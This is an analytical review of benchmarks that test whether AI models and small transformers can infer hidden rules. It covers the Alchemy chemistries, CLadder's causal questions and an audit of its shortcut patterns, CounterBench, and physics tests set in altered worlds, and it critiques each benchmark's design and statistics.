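Researchers can train a small network and test it as it learns Alchemy's fixed part, which they can't do with a commercial model. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) did this in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, using a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about two million parameters. They used only complete cubes, counting 1,571 (the 2021 rules give 1,536), and kept a tenth for testing. They gave the network examples of what potions did in one chemistry, and it had to predict which of 108 conceivable stones a further potion would produce.

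In the main task, the examples left out one pair of potions. If green and red are missing, for instance, the other potions link the stones into two separate squares, one purple and one blue. The network has to work out how the stones in one square correspond to those in the other. The answer follows from the fixed rules, under which each potion acts in the same direction in both squares. A purple stone that turquoise and yellow can both change must match the blue stone that they can both change.

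The network learned in stages. Within about 100 passes through the training data, it had stopped naming stones that did not occur in the current chemistry. Next it learned to pick neighbours of the stone in question, but it did not reliably choose the correct square until about 300 passes. In the middle stage it used the stones' values as a shortcut. For example, the neighbours of a stone worth 15 are always worth 1, so the value alone rules out most of the stones in the cube. But two of those three neighbours lie in the wrong square, so for a while, as the network learned to pick neighbours, it chose the wrong square more often than it would have by chance.

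To check this explanation, Saha and colleagues hid the value of the stone in question at test time. The order of the later stages reversed, and the network was now better at choosing the square than the exact stone. Its accuracy passed 40% but never reached 100%, although the other examples still determined the answer. Every stone in training had a value, so the unfamiliar input may explain part of the loss.

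The test chemistries were also less new than a random split suggests. A complete cube allows only 32 sets of stones with their values, and each set occurs with 48 arrangements of the potions. Because nine-tenths of the chemistries were used for training, the training data almost certainly included every set. Only the pairings of sets with potion arrangements were new, so the network's early success at naming the right eight stones may be partly due to memorization.

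Two further tasks compared working forwards with working backwards. When the examples showed every step, predicting the result of five potions in a row took no more training than predicting the result of two. When the examples showed only sequences and the question was about a single potion, longer sequences took longer to train. Saha and colleagues conclude that combining steps is easier for the network than taking sequences apart. But the forward task never needed more than 273 tokens of input, while the backward task grew from 581 tokens to 3,605, so the longer input may explain some of the extra training. The cube may also make the forward task easier, because no corner is ever more than three steps away.

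### Choosing experiments and changing hidden laws

A player of Alchemy has to choose informative experiments and score points at the same time, so a low score could come from failing at either. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, removed the points. They trained a transformer to predict the results of random experiments and then froze it. A second network learned to choose experiments for it and could use any stone and any potion at each step. They tested how well the first network could then predict ten results it had not seen.

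When the chemistry was reliable, the second network did well with a reward for finding surprising results. The researchers then made one kind of stone in each episode give random results. The same reward then led to worse predictions than choosing experiments at random, because random results stay surprising however often one sees them. A reward for results that improve later predictions held up best. Such noise also makes a chemistry harder to identify, since a single odd result no longer rules anything out. Adding it to tests of language models would separate those that look for explanations from those that only pursue results they failed to predict.

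ChemWorld (Qiu and colleagues, 2026) replaces potions with chemical procedures, which it offers as programmable modules. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such worlds as allowing controlled changes to the private laws while the public experimental conditions stay the same. A new episode of Alchemy also changes hidden rules, but it changes several at once and introduces new stones and potions. If two worlds differ only in one law, any difference in their results must come from that law. A model that makes the same prediction in both worlds, after its experiments came out differently, is ignoring its evidence. Chemical procedures are less novel than Alchemy's potions, however, because they have real counterparts, and what a model has read about those may help it in one world and mislead it in the next.

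## CLadder: causal questions generated from graphs

CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, states the causes and the numbers, and the model has to work out what follows, whereas players of Alchemy have to find out the rules by experiment. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes CLadder as a set of about 10,000 problems, each of which contains all the information needed to identify the answer.

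Jin and colleagues wanted to distinguish causal reasoning from repeating causal claims a model has read. Earlier datasets asked about everyday causes and had no formal rules for constructing questions. *CRAwDAD* (2025), a later study of reasoning models on CLadder, explains that this left no way to tell whether a model had reasoned or was acting as a "causal parrot".

### From a graph to a yes-or-no question

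The generator starts with a graph of which variables directly affect which others. It then sets probabilities for each variable given its direct causes and picks one of ten types of question. A story supplies names for the variables, and templates turn everything into English. Since the graph and the probabilities form a structural causal model, a program can compute the correct answer, which is always yes or no.

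A question of this kind might ask whether drinking a herbal tea raises the chance of a long fever. Half the patients have a mild infection and half a severe one. Among mild cases, 10% of patients who do not drink the tea get a long fever, compared with 20% of those who do. Among severe cases, the figures are 70% and 80%. The tea is drunk by 90% of mild cases but only 10% of severe cases. For 2,000 patients, this gives the following numbers.

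| Infection | Tea drinkers | Long fevers among them | Others | Long fevers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 900 | 180 | 100 | 10 |
| Severe | 100 | 80 | 900 | 630 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 (26%) | 1,000 | 640 (64%) |

Someone who only watches these patients will think that the tea prevents long fevers. In fact it makes them more likely in both groups, and the tea drinkers do better only because most of them have mild infections. The infection is a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. To find the effect of the tea, one has to imagine giving it to everyone, or to no one, without changing who has which infection. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" marks a variable that someone has set by force:

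P(fever | tea) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26
P(fever | no tea) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.64
P(fever | do(tea)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5
P(fever | do(no tea)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4

The first two lines weight the infections by their frequency among drinkers and non-drinkers, and the last two by their frequency in the whole population. Forcing the tea on everyone raises the rate of long fevers from 40% to 50%, so the answer is yes.

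CLadder's questions cover the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Association questions are about what one would observe, such as the 26% of tea drinkers who had a long fever. Intervention questions are about the effect of forcing a variable to take a certain value. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to the same individuals under other conditions. For example, of the 1,000 tea drinkers, 900 had mild cases and 100 had severe ones, and 260 had a long fever. Without the tea, 10% of the mild cases and 70% of the severe ones would have had a long fever, for a total of 160.

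The answer can depend on the direction of a single arrow. Suppose the tea affects how severe the infection becomes, rather than the infection affecting who drinks it. The table of patients could be the same, but forcing the tea on everyone would now lower the rate of long fevers from 64% to 26%. The tea would still add 10 points directly, but it would take away 48 by making infections milder. CLadder has separate question types for direct and indirect effects.

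### Nonsense names, false names and real ones

CLadder's public data come in several versions that differ mainly in how the story relates to the rules. In the "easy" version, the direction of each effect is fixed for a given story, and the "hard" version reverses these directions. A third version replaces the nouns with nonsense words, and another pairs ordinary nouns with relations that defy common sense. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) reproduce an example of the last kind in *CounterBench*, a later benchmark of counterfactual questions, in which the cause of a room being dark is changed from blowing out a candle to having a brother.

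Jin and colleagues found that nonsense words made essentially no difference to performance. The same is true of GPT-5.5, a much newer OpenAI model from 2026, which scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on all four public versions when it reasoned before answering. It was evidently not relying on familiar names, but this control cannot detect a shortcut based on the numbers or the wording of the questions, because renaming leaves both unchanged.

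Li and Russo (2026) deliberately put real names on random graphs in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, which uses language models to help work out which variables cause which. The model sees only the variables' names and descriptions, so it could infer nothing from nonsense names. Published graphs would also be unsuitable, because the model may have memorised them. Li and Russo therefore generate random graphs and take the names from CauseNet, a collection of real causal relations. The graph as a whole is new, but the model may have seen each of its arrows in training. Such graphs suit a test of how well a model uses causal knowledge, but in a test of whether it can follow an unfamiliar mechanism, the model could answer partly from memory.

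*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) also takes some of its names from CauseNet, and a language model builds a story around them. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation erodes the soil, and an unmeasured property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The model being tested receives the story and a table of data, which it can write code to analyse. To check whether answers depend on which real causal pairs appear, Leban and colleagues changed only the story and the names, and found that results were stable.

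Unlike CLadder, CausalDS includes questions that cannot be answered from the graph and data, and the correct response to these is to decline to answer. On tasks scored as right or wrong, which include these questions, GPT-6 Astra averaged 96.1% over three runs, compared with 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. Each run had only about 34 tasks scored this way.

### Higher scores, and patterns in the questions

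Jin and colleagues found that the first models they tested scored only slightly above chance, and concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". They also developed CausalCoT, a prompt that leads a model through extracting the graph, identifying the type of question and writing the formula. They reported that it helped.

Scores have since risen greatly. In October 2026, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) published *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, an audit that examines what those high scores mean. They used CLadder's generator to make 9,866 new questions and tested older and newer models on them. The table compares some of the results, in percent, with those of a random forest, a simple statistical classifier that combines many decision trees. A deterministic counterfactual is a "what if" question in which every cause produces its effect with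 certainty. The collider bias questions concern two variables that affect a third but not each other.

| | All questions | Average effect of an intervention | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0 | 98.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 94.2 | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 91.7 | 99.6 | 58.6 | 88.9 |
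| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 96.2 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 94.7 | 99.6 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 97.4 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.5 | 99.1 | 69.7 | 93.4 |

The random forest's inputs were features such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities in it, how these compared in size, and whether the question contained strings like "increase" or "less likely". They did not include the graph or the story. After training on some of the generated questions, the forest got 87% of the others right. A second forest, which used a numerical summary of the text from BERT, an older language model, got 76%.

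One pattern accounts for much of this success. Many questions about the average effect of an intervention give the probability of the outcome without the cause and then with it. Comparing these two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the correct answer almost every time, even for some questions with as many as seven probabilities.

The tea question shows how that can work despite a confounder. If the question lists the fever rates in the order given above, the first two are 10% and 20%, and comparing them gives the correct answer, though partly by luck. If the tea lowered the rate among severe cases from 70% to 50%, giving it to everyone would reduce long fevers from 40% to 35%, but the first two numbers would still be 10% and 20%. The comparison is reliable only if the effect has the same direction in every group. Clarke and colleagues found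 in the code that CLadder gives each of its 37 ordinary stories fixed directions of effect, which probably explains why the shortcut works so often.

The code for collider bias questions has a plainer defect. It doesn't use the graph or the numbers, so the answer depends only on the wording. The answer is always no when the question asks whether one variable affects the other, and always yes when it asks whether one does not affect the other.

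The generator can also produce only a limited number of different questions of some types. Clarke and colleagues aimed for 1,200 of each type, but their settings could produce only 960 different deterministic counterfactuals, 432 questions about collider bias and 74 about which variables to adjust for. A newly generated test set could therefore contain exact copies of questions that have been public since 2023. A new batch of the two-switch devices described earlier could have the same problem.

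### Learning the generator

Clarke and colleagues tested how quickly language models pick up such patterns by training four open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on CLadder's public data. They chose models that had probably seen little or none of it. The training rewarded only the final yes or no, without any working. All four models scored between 52.1% and 63.9% on the new questions before training, above 80% after 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000.

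The models improved at about the same rate despite their very different sizes, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that the models were learning superficial features. It could also mean that the task is easy to learn once a model has seen enough answers. Either way, a model whose training data include a few thousand CLadder questions could get a high score without its developer intending it.

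Such exposure is likely, since more than 380 papers cite CLadder, over 20 other evaluations use its data, and copies have spread through public code repositories. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, produced text in CLadder's style without being asked. They conclude that high scores most likely come from superficial patterns that models learned from the generator's public output.

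The GPT-4 version in the table dates from June 2023, before CLadder was published, so exposure to the benchmark does not explain its score of 71.0%. Exposure may explain some of the later improvement, but a model can score well above chance without it.

Some developers deliberately train models on generated causal questions. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) describes CauGym, a set of training and test questions, and a 14-billion-parameter model that improved through reinforcement learning. The study reports that the trained model also did well on CLadder and three other causal benchmarks. Clarke and colleagues object that the study did not examine whether the model had learned to reason or to use shortcuts. Good results on other benchmarks are evidence of reasoning only to the extent that those benchmarks do not share the patterns in the training questions.

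Training on generated questions extends beyond causal ones. Reasoning Gym, a public library of generators for puzzles and problems with automatically checked answers, was built to supply training material for reinforcement learning. Once a developer has trained a model on a generator's output, new instances from that generator mostly measure how well the training worked, as with the murder mysteries in MuSR.

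### What happens when parts of a question are missing

A model may not use a shortcut even if it is good enough to answer the questions, so Clarke and colleagues removed parts of the questions and retested five frontier models. Removing the background conditions, the description of the graph, or both reduced accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They then removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. They had expected 50% in these cases, and concluded that the models were unlikely to be performing formal causal reasoning.

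However, removing the description of the graph does not always remove the information in it. The tea question also includes the percentage of patients who drink the tea, which is 90% of mild cases and 10% of severe cases. A reader who sees only those figures will naturally assume that the infection influences who drinks the tea, and get the right answer. A stronger test would give the models the table of patients and change only the arrow between tea and infection, which changes the correct answer from yes to no. A model that gave the same answer both times would not be using the graph.

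We also shouldn't expect chance accuracy when some evidence remains. Without the first rate in the tea question, a reader still knows that the tea raises the rate of long fevers from 70% to 80% in severe cases, and can reasonably guess that it does something similar in mild ones. Even without any numbers, the story may suggest the direction of the effect. A model that had to answer yes or no would be right to use such clues, and this would not show how it answers when it has all the numbers. Letting models decline to answer, as CausalDS does, would show whether they notice that something is missing.

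Another experiment gives better evidence of fragile behaviour. Clarke and colleagues removed one token at a time from questions about a variable's overall probability and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. The model answered one question correctly every time, but was almost always wrong when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question, it was right only 8% of the time before any token was removed. These results appear to come from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which scores 74.9% on this type of question. With reasoning it scores 99.1%, so the experiment may show how the model guesses when it can't work through the calculation first.

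The scores by question type also fit poorly with the idea that the models learned the generator's patterns. Collider bias questions have the simplest pattern, and the random forest got all of them right, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse, even with reasoning. Neither random forest did better than about chance on deterministic counterfactuals, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 93% with reasoning. Without reasoning, the same two models scored only 70% and 72%, which suggests that their higher scores came from working through the steps rather than from some pattern outside the forests' features.

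Comparing individual questions would be more informative than comparing types. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) did this for 19 benchmarks, including CLadder, in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*. They trained simple classifiers on words and pairs of words, then checked whether language models did better on the questions the classifiers answered correctly. They found moderate evidence of this for models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer, but caution that it is not conclusive because those questions might simply be easier.

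### CounterBench and the one-word prompt

A model that has learned causal reasoning, from CLadder or elsewhere, should do well on similar questions from a different generator. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, which contains 1,200 deterministic counterfactuals with nonsense names. Half of the answers are yes, so always answering yes would score 50%. The commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

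In one CounterBench question, each event happens only under the condition stated for it:

- Splee, Blen and Druk happen if Nuv does.
- Plog happens if Druk does not.
- Skrim happens if Plog does.
- Zimb happens if either Skrim or Druk does.
- Yurd happens if Zimb does, and Wrox happens if Yurd does.

The model has to say whether Wrox would happen without Nuv and Splee. Without Nuv there is no Druk, and without Druk, Plog happens. Plog causes Skrim, and Zimb, Yurd and Wrox follow, so the answer is yes. In an example that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a model following the CausalCoT prompt drew every arrow correctly but missed the "not" in the link from Druk to Plog. It concluded that without Druk there would be no Plog, and answered no.

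Answering the question takes about seven small steps, so a model that has to answer immediately is at a disadvantage. According to the audit's results table, the commercial models received a "one-word prompt". Chen and colleagues had already measured how much the prompt matters. GPT-4o scored 52.8% when it answered directly, close to the audit's 52.2%, and 75.8% with CausalCoT. Their own prompt, which includes worked examples and has the model track each event in turn, raised this to 89.4%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 51.9% to 91.8%. Several models that answered directly gave the same answer to every question in some categories, which guarantees a score of exactly 50%. For a model like GPT-4o, then, a score near chance reflects how the test was run at least as much as the model's ability.

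The prompt does not fully explain the results for newer models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% and 52.1% with reasoning switched on, which lets a model work through the steps before giving its one-word answer. It is hard to see why they would fail completely here after getting more than 93% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right. They may have interpreted the questions differently from how Chen and colleagues intended, or a fault in the test may have affected their answers. Two doctoral students averaged 97.75% on 200 CounterBench questions, but only after practice examples and a discussion of the guidelines. A useful first check would be to count how often each model answered yes, since a model that always answers no has a different problem from one that wrongly answers yes to some questions and no to others.

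The random forest's score is just as odd. Clarke and colleagues write that it "transfers" to CounterBench, which implies that they trained it on CLadder. Yet on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals, the type most like CounterBench, a forest with the same kind of features did no better than chance. If they trained it on CounterBench instead, the 79.1% would show only that CounterBench has shortcuts of its own, which it probably does. When a single chain of causes has no negation, removing the first event always prevents the last, so the answer can be "yes" only if there is a negated cause or an alternative one. Such causes affect the wording of the question, for example by adding the word "or", which is one of the forest's features.

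The four open models that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLadder also did better on CounterBench than the commercial models. They scored about 50% before training and between 59.2% and 71.5% after training on 4,000 CLadder examples, so at least part of what they learned was useful outside CLadder. This is a problem for the explanation by exposure, because commercial models that had learned CLadder's patterns in the same way should have improved on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models do not seem to rely on the same transferable features as the random forest and the trained models.

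A high score on CLadder is not enough to show causal reasoning, since the audit found that a program can get 87% without using information about the causes. The audit does not show that frontier models get their scores in the same way.

### Withheld generators and trained baselines

Clarke and colleagues suggest three options. The first is to build a generator realistic enough that any patterns in its output would also hold outside the test, though they doubt this is achievable. The second is to keep the generator and its output private. Organisers of competitions for statistical methods of causal inference have done this with some success, and some of the physics tests discussed later use held-out worlds for the same reason. The third is to train a simple model on the public data and report its score next to the language models' scores.

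Keeping a generator private makes its defects harder for outsiders to find. Clarke and colleagues found the defect in the collider bias questions by reading CLadder's code. If Jin and colleagues had kept the code private, the defect might still be unknown. An evaluator could let a few outside auditors inspect a private generator, but every test of a commercial model also sends questions to the company that runs it. CausalDS, by Leban and colleagues, offers partial protection because it hides the answers from the model during a test and can draw a fresh exam at any time. But its code is public, so a developer could train a model on its output.

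A trained baseline is easy to run and would have exposed CLadder's problem early, though its value depends on the features it uses. Clarke and colleagues note that Pacchiardi and colleagues rated CLadder among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts. That study's classifiers counted words, so they could not compare two probabilities, whereas the random forest received that comparison as an input. A low baseline score therefore shows only that one set of features was not enough. Evaluators should discount the questions on which a baseline scores high, which leaves the deterministic counterfactuals as the most informative part of CLadder.

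Some of the patterns also look easier to repair than Clarke and colleagues suggest. They regard the patterns as a by-product of generating questions by program, not as easily fixed design flaws. The rule for collider bias is a few lines of code, and a generator could draw effects that differ in direction between groups, as in the version of the tea question where severe cases benefit. If the answers to half of the questions contradicted the comparison of the first two numbers, that shortcut would do no better than chance. Evaluators would still have to find each subtler pattern before they could balance it this way.

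Tests can also grade a model's method as well as its answer. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoVerifier, a program that checks the formula a model writes for a causal question. Formulas that look different can be equivalent for a given graph, so the program searches for a sequence of valid steps from the model's formula to the correct one. On CLadder, it accepted 94% of the formulas from Mistral-7B, of which only 58% matched the expected text exactly.

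In the tea question, such a check would require the model to give a formula that weights the two infections by how common each is in the whole population. A model that only compared 10% with 20% would not have derived this formula, but it could have memorised it from a textbook on causal inference, so the check works best on graphs whose formulas are not in any textbook.

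## Physics worlds described in everyday language

DoVerifier grades one step of a model's work, the formula it writes for a causal question. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, set out to grade four steps: finding a world's laws, stating them precisely, predicting with them and checking the result. The July 2026 preprint describes three worlds in ten or twelve everyday observations each, without equations or terms such as "inertia". Zhang also banned such terms from the rules the models wrote, so that the models could not bring in the real laws along with the vocabulary.

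### A world where force sets speed

In Newton's physics, force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma), so a steady push makes a body go faster and faster. In Zhang's simplest world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), so a steady push gives a steady speed. A force of 6 on a mass of 2 produces a speed of 6/2 = 3 at once, and the body covers 3 × 4 = 12 units in four seconds. Under Newton's law, the same push gives an acceleration of 3, and a body starting from rest covers ½ × 3 × 4² = 24 units in the same time. The table shows both bodies' motion for two more seconds after the push ends.

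| Time | Distance if F = mv | Distance if F = ma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 seconds | 6 | 6 |
| 4 seconds (push ends) | 12 | 24 |
| 6 seconds | 12 | 48 |

When the push ends, a body in the F = mv world stops immediately, while a body in Newton's world keeps moving at the speed it has reached, 12. In the F = mv world, everything also falls at the same constant speed, because the downward pull on a body is proportional to its mass and the mass cancels out.

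The models were given observations in everyday language instead of this law. In these observations, a block moves at full speed as soon as a pull begins, pulling twice as hard doubles its speed, and the same pull moves a block twice as heavy at half the speed. Another observation is that "the instant the pull is released, the block halts where it is," and in another, a stone that leaves a moving hand drops straight down.

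### Aristotle's mechanics and Decay World

The second world follows Aristotle's physics. Heavier bodies fall faster, thicker substances slow them down, and each substance moves toward its natural place, so fire rises and stone falls. A pushed body stops when the pushing stops, the heavens follow different rules, and a vacuum is impossible. The text given to the models describes an iron ball that lands before a dried pea when both are dropped from a tower, a cart that slows and stops once the pusher lets go, and a candle flame that points upward even when someone tilts the candle.

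Zhang designed Decay World to be the hardest. Each second, every measured quantity keeps only 99% of its value, with no friction or escaping heat to explain the loss. Three of the ten observations contain the numbers needed to work out the rate. The swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, a sealed cup of water cools from 353 to 319 kelvin in 10 seconds, and a top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds:

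(3.7/10)^(1/100) ≈ (319/353)^(1/10) ≈ (60.5/100)^(1/50) ≈ 0.99

A model that has found the rule can predict that a flywheel spinning at 200 radians per second will slow to 200 × 0.99^100 ≈ 73 radians per second after 100 seconds.

### Four stages in separate sessions

Each run has four stages.

1. Induction: the model reads the observations and writes the smallest set of rules that explains them.
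2. Formulation: it rewrites its rules so that someone else could apply them, with definitions, limits and boundary cases.
3. Prediction: it uses the rewritten rules to predict what happens in five new situations.
4. Review: it rereads its three earlier answers and looks for mistakes.

Every stage runs in a new session, and the model receives only the final text of its earlier answers, not its hidden reasoning. Zhang split the test into stages partly to stop an early mistake from affecting the later ones, but it still can, because the model predicts from its own rules, right or wrong. Giving every model the correct rules before the prediction stage would test how well it applies rules separately from how well it finds them.

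Before each round, Zhang wrote the prompts, the pass criteria and some forecasts of the results into a file and locked it with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later edit. This prevents an experimenter from quietly relaxing the criteria after seeing the answers. It still allows a second attempt, and the main results for the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds come from a second registered round, for which Zhang added the request for the smallest set of rules. That request raised the pass rates in both worlds.

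A Claude model and a GPT model judged each answer independently. If they disagreed on more than 25% of a round's verdicts, a human decided the disputed cases. This happened in all three worlds. To pass, a run had to get through the first three stages, including all five predictions. In the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, the rules also had to be economical and well organised. The review stage did not count towards a pass.

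### Who passed, and where the numbers went wrong

Zhang ran each model five times in each world.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The first two worlds tie because runs are also checked for organisation. GPT-5.5 got the physics of the F = mv world right in all five runs, but three of them failed because the rules were poorly organised. If only physics counted, the F = mv world would have nine passes and the Aristotelian world would still have six.

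Zhang writes that Gemini brought F = ma back in four of its five runs in the F = mv world, but the predictions don't support this. None of the three models' 45 numerical predictions there had the wrong direction or ratio, whereas a model using F = ma would have predicted that pushing a block for twice as long moves it four times as far. Gemini's rules may have broken a criterion in a way that didn't affect the numbers, such as by using a banned word.

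In Decay World, the models gave 60 numerical predictions. All had the right direction and 37 had the right ratio. Zhang attributes the other 23 to slips back into standard physics, most often treating energy as the quantity that decays. The energy of a spinning flywheel is proportional to the square of its speed, so if the energy lost 1% per second, the wheel would still be turning at about 121 radians per second after 100 seconds, instead of 73. The observations rule this out, because the spring's swing shrank to 3.7 cm and would have shrunk only to 6 cm if its energy had decayed at that rate. But the models no longer have access to the observations when they make their predictions.

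The perfect record on direction is less impressive than it sounds, because almost every observation describes something running down. The 23 slips also include every wrong ratio, whatever its cause, so a mistake in raising 0.99 to the sixtieth power would be counted the same way as a return to real physics. Only three runs reached the prediction stage with rules that had passed both earlier stages. All three failed there, which suggests difficulty applying the rule, but in the other twelve runs the wrong numbers may have come from wrong rules. Oddly, the one run with five correct predictions, by Gemini, had failed both earlier stages.

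### When the real laws intrude

Zhang found several signs of modern physics in the Aristotelian answers. Claude called some bodies "denser" and described bodies speeding up, although no observation mentions a change of speed during a fall. Zhang also lists Gemini's prediction that an arrow drops straight down as soon as it leaves the bow. That prediction can't come from Newtonian physics, in which the arrow keeps moving forward, as it does in the observations.

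A cleaner way to measure how much real laws influence a model's answers is to give it the same task with the real law and with an altered one. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with laws from the history of science and with relations from papers published after the models' training data ended. In one version of the test, a model is given the results of four experiments and has to recover the exact formula. The average success rate across nine models fell from 58.6% on the real historical laws to zero on the altered ones, and from 21.3% on the real recent relations to 8.9% on their altered versions.

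Much of the fall could come from losing a memorised answer, since four results may be enough to confirm a formula the models already know but not to find a new one. The models recovered altered versions of recent relations more often than altered versions of famous laws, which is better evidence that familiarity hurts performance, but only if the two sets of alterations were equally hard.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modified published formulas and scored how much of the new structure a model recovered. A model earned half marks for finding the published formula without the new terms. Eight of the 14 models averaged between 0.46 and 0.53, which could mean that they usually found only the published formula, but a mixture of full successes and failures could produce the same average. GPT-6 scored highest, at 0.72.

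Similar problems appear outside written physics. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) reports that models showed only weak ability to infer altered physical laws from examples in InPhyRe, a test built on pictures of collisions that break laws such as the conservation of momentum. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) reports that models often ignored a changed premise and relied only on stored knowledge when questions needed several steps of general knowledge.

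### How new the worlds are

Zhang argues that a model cannot have seen a standard answer for these worlds, but this is untrue of Aristotle's mechanics, which textbooks discuss at length. Zhang chose it because textbooks usually present it as wrong, so it tests whether a model can set that criticism aside.

The F = mv world also has precedents. *Special relativity as the limit of an Aristotelian universal friction theory* (2014) puts Aristotle's mechanics into modern form by making velocity proportional to force and inversely proportional to mass, which is Zhang's law. *Is General Relativity a (partial) Return of Aristotelian Physics?* (2016) also makes force proportional to velocity, and adds that this remains true in modern physics where there is friction and acceleration is negligible. *On the viability of higher order theories* (2025) gives a similar reading, using the example of a cart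 that stops when the horse stops pulling. A model that recognised the pattern could recall much of the answer, though not all of it, because heavier bodies fall faster in Aristotle's world but not in Zhang's F = mv world.

Decay World has a better claim to novelty because textbooks routinely cover exponential decay but don't give springs, hot water and orbits the same rate. Zhang has since published the observations, criteria and expected answers for all three worlds, so newer models may have trained on them.

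### Whether the observations settle the answers

Zhang's models can't gather more evidence, unlike those in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which run experiments in simulated worlds. Zhang's test therefore depends on whether ten or twelve observations are enough.

In the F = mv world, the observations are nearly enough to determine the rule. Two people pushing together produce the sum of their separate paces, so pace is proportional to force. Only one direct comparison shows the effect of weight: a block twice as heavy moves at half the pace. A rule that halves the pace for every extra block's weight would also fit, but it predicts a quarter of the pace for a block three times as heavy, instead of a third. The predictions never test such a case, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the results. Counting the rules that fit the evidence would reveal such gaps before a test begins.

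A more serious problem with the Aristotelian observations is that all twelve are also true of our own world. Iron balls do land before dried peas in air, and carts do stop. *Aristotle's Physics* (2013) describes Aristotle's mechanics as a correct approximation to Newton's for bodies moving through air or water. A model that explains the observations with Newton's laws has therefore failed to guess which of two adequate theories the criteria favour, but it has not misread the evidence.

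Some of the expected predictions also go beyond the evidence. One is that a stone twice as heavy as another will sink to the bottom of a pond in about half the time, but none of the observations includes a measured time or weight. Another question describes a feather dropped in a chamber without air. The correct response is that such a chamber cannot exist, but giving it requires remembering Aristotle, and the test is meant to rule out memory. In one run, Claude failed this question by predicting that the feather would fall straight down. Zhang counts this answer as an intrusion of real physics, but it is also a reasonable inference from the observations, in which thicker substances slow a falling body more.

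The orbit question in Decay World is also ambiguous. A marble circles a heavy sphere at a radius of one metre, and Zhang expects the radius to shrink by 1% per second, to 0.55 metres after a minute. But the observation about orbits is only that the radius slowly decreases, with no rate given, and other observations describe moving bodies that lose speed. If the marble's motion decays in the same way under ordinary gravity, its angular momentum (mass times speed times radius) falls by 1% per second. The radius is proportional to the square of angular momentum, so it shrinks to about 0.30 metres.

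That answer would be wrong under Zhang's criteria, but the expected answer also has a problem. Under ordinary gravity, a marble moves faster in a smaller orbit, so its speed rises by about 35% as the radius falls to 0.55 metres. But every measurable quantity in Decay World is supposed to decline. Only one run got every prediction right, so this question could account for up to 14 of the 23 wrong ratios. A breakdown of the errors by question would show whether it did.

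### What fifteen runs can support

With 6 passes in 15 runs, the underlying pass rate could plausibly be from 16% to 68%. For a single model that passes 3 of 5, the range is about 15% to 95%. Zhang therefore presents the results as a description of these runs and does not claim that any model is reliably better than another, but does rate GPT-5.5 best and Gemini worst at setting modern physics aside in the Aristotelian world. If the runs were independent, a drop as large as the one from 6 passes to none would occur by chance about 2% of the time. However, each model answered the same prompts five times, with randomness turned down where its provider allowed this, so the runs are more like repeated measurements than separate tests.

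The main problem is that there is only one world at each level of difficulty, and more runs of the same prompts would not solve it. Decay World differs from the F = mv world in its number of domains, its longer list of banned words and its harder arithmetic, and any of these could have caused the failures. The requirement to get everything right also lowers the score. If each numerical prediction in Decay World had an independent 62% chance of being correct, only about one run in seven would get all four right.

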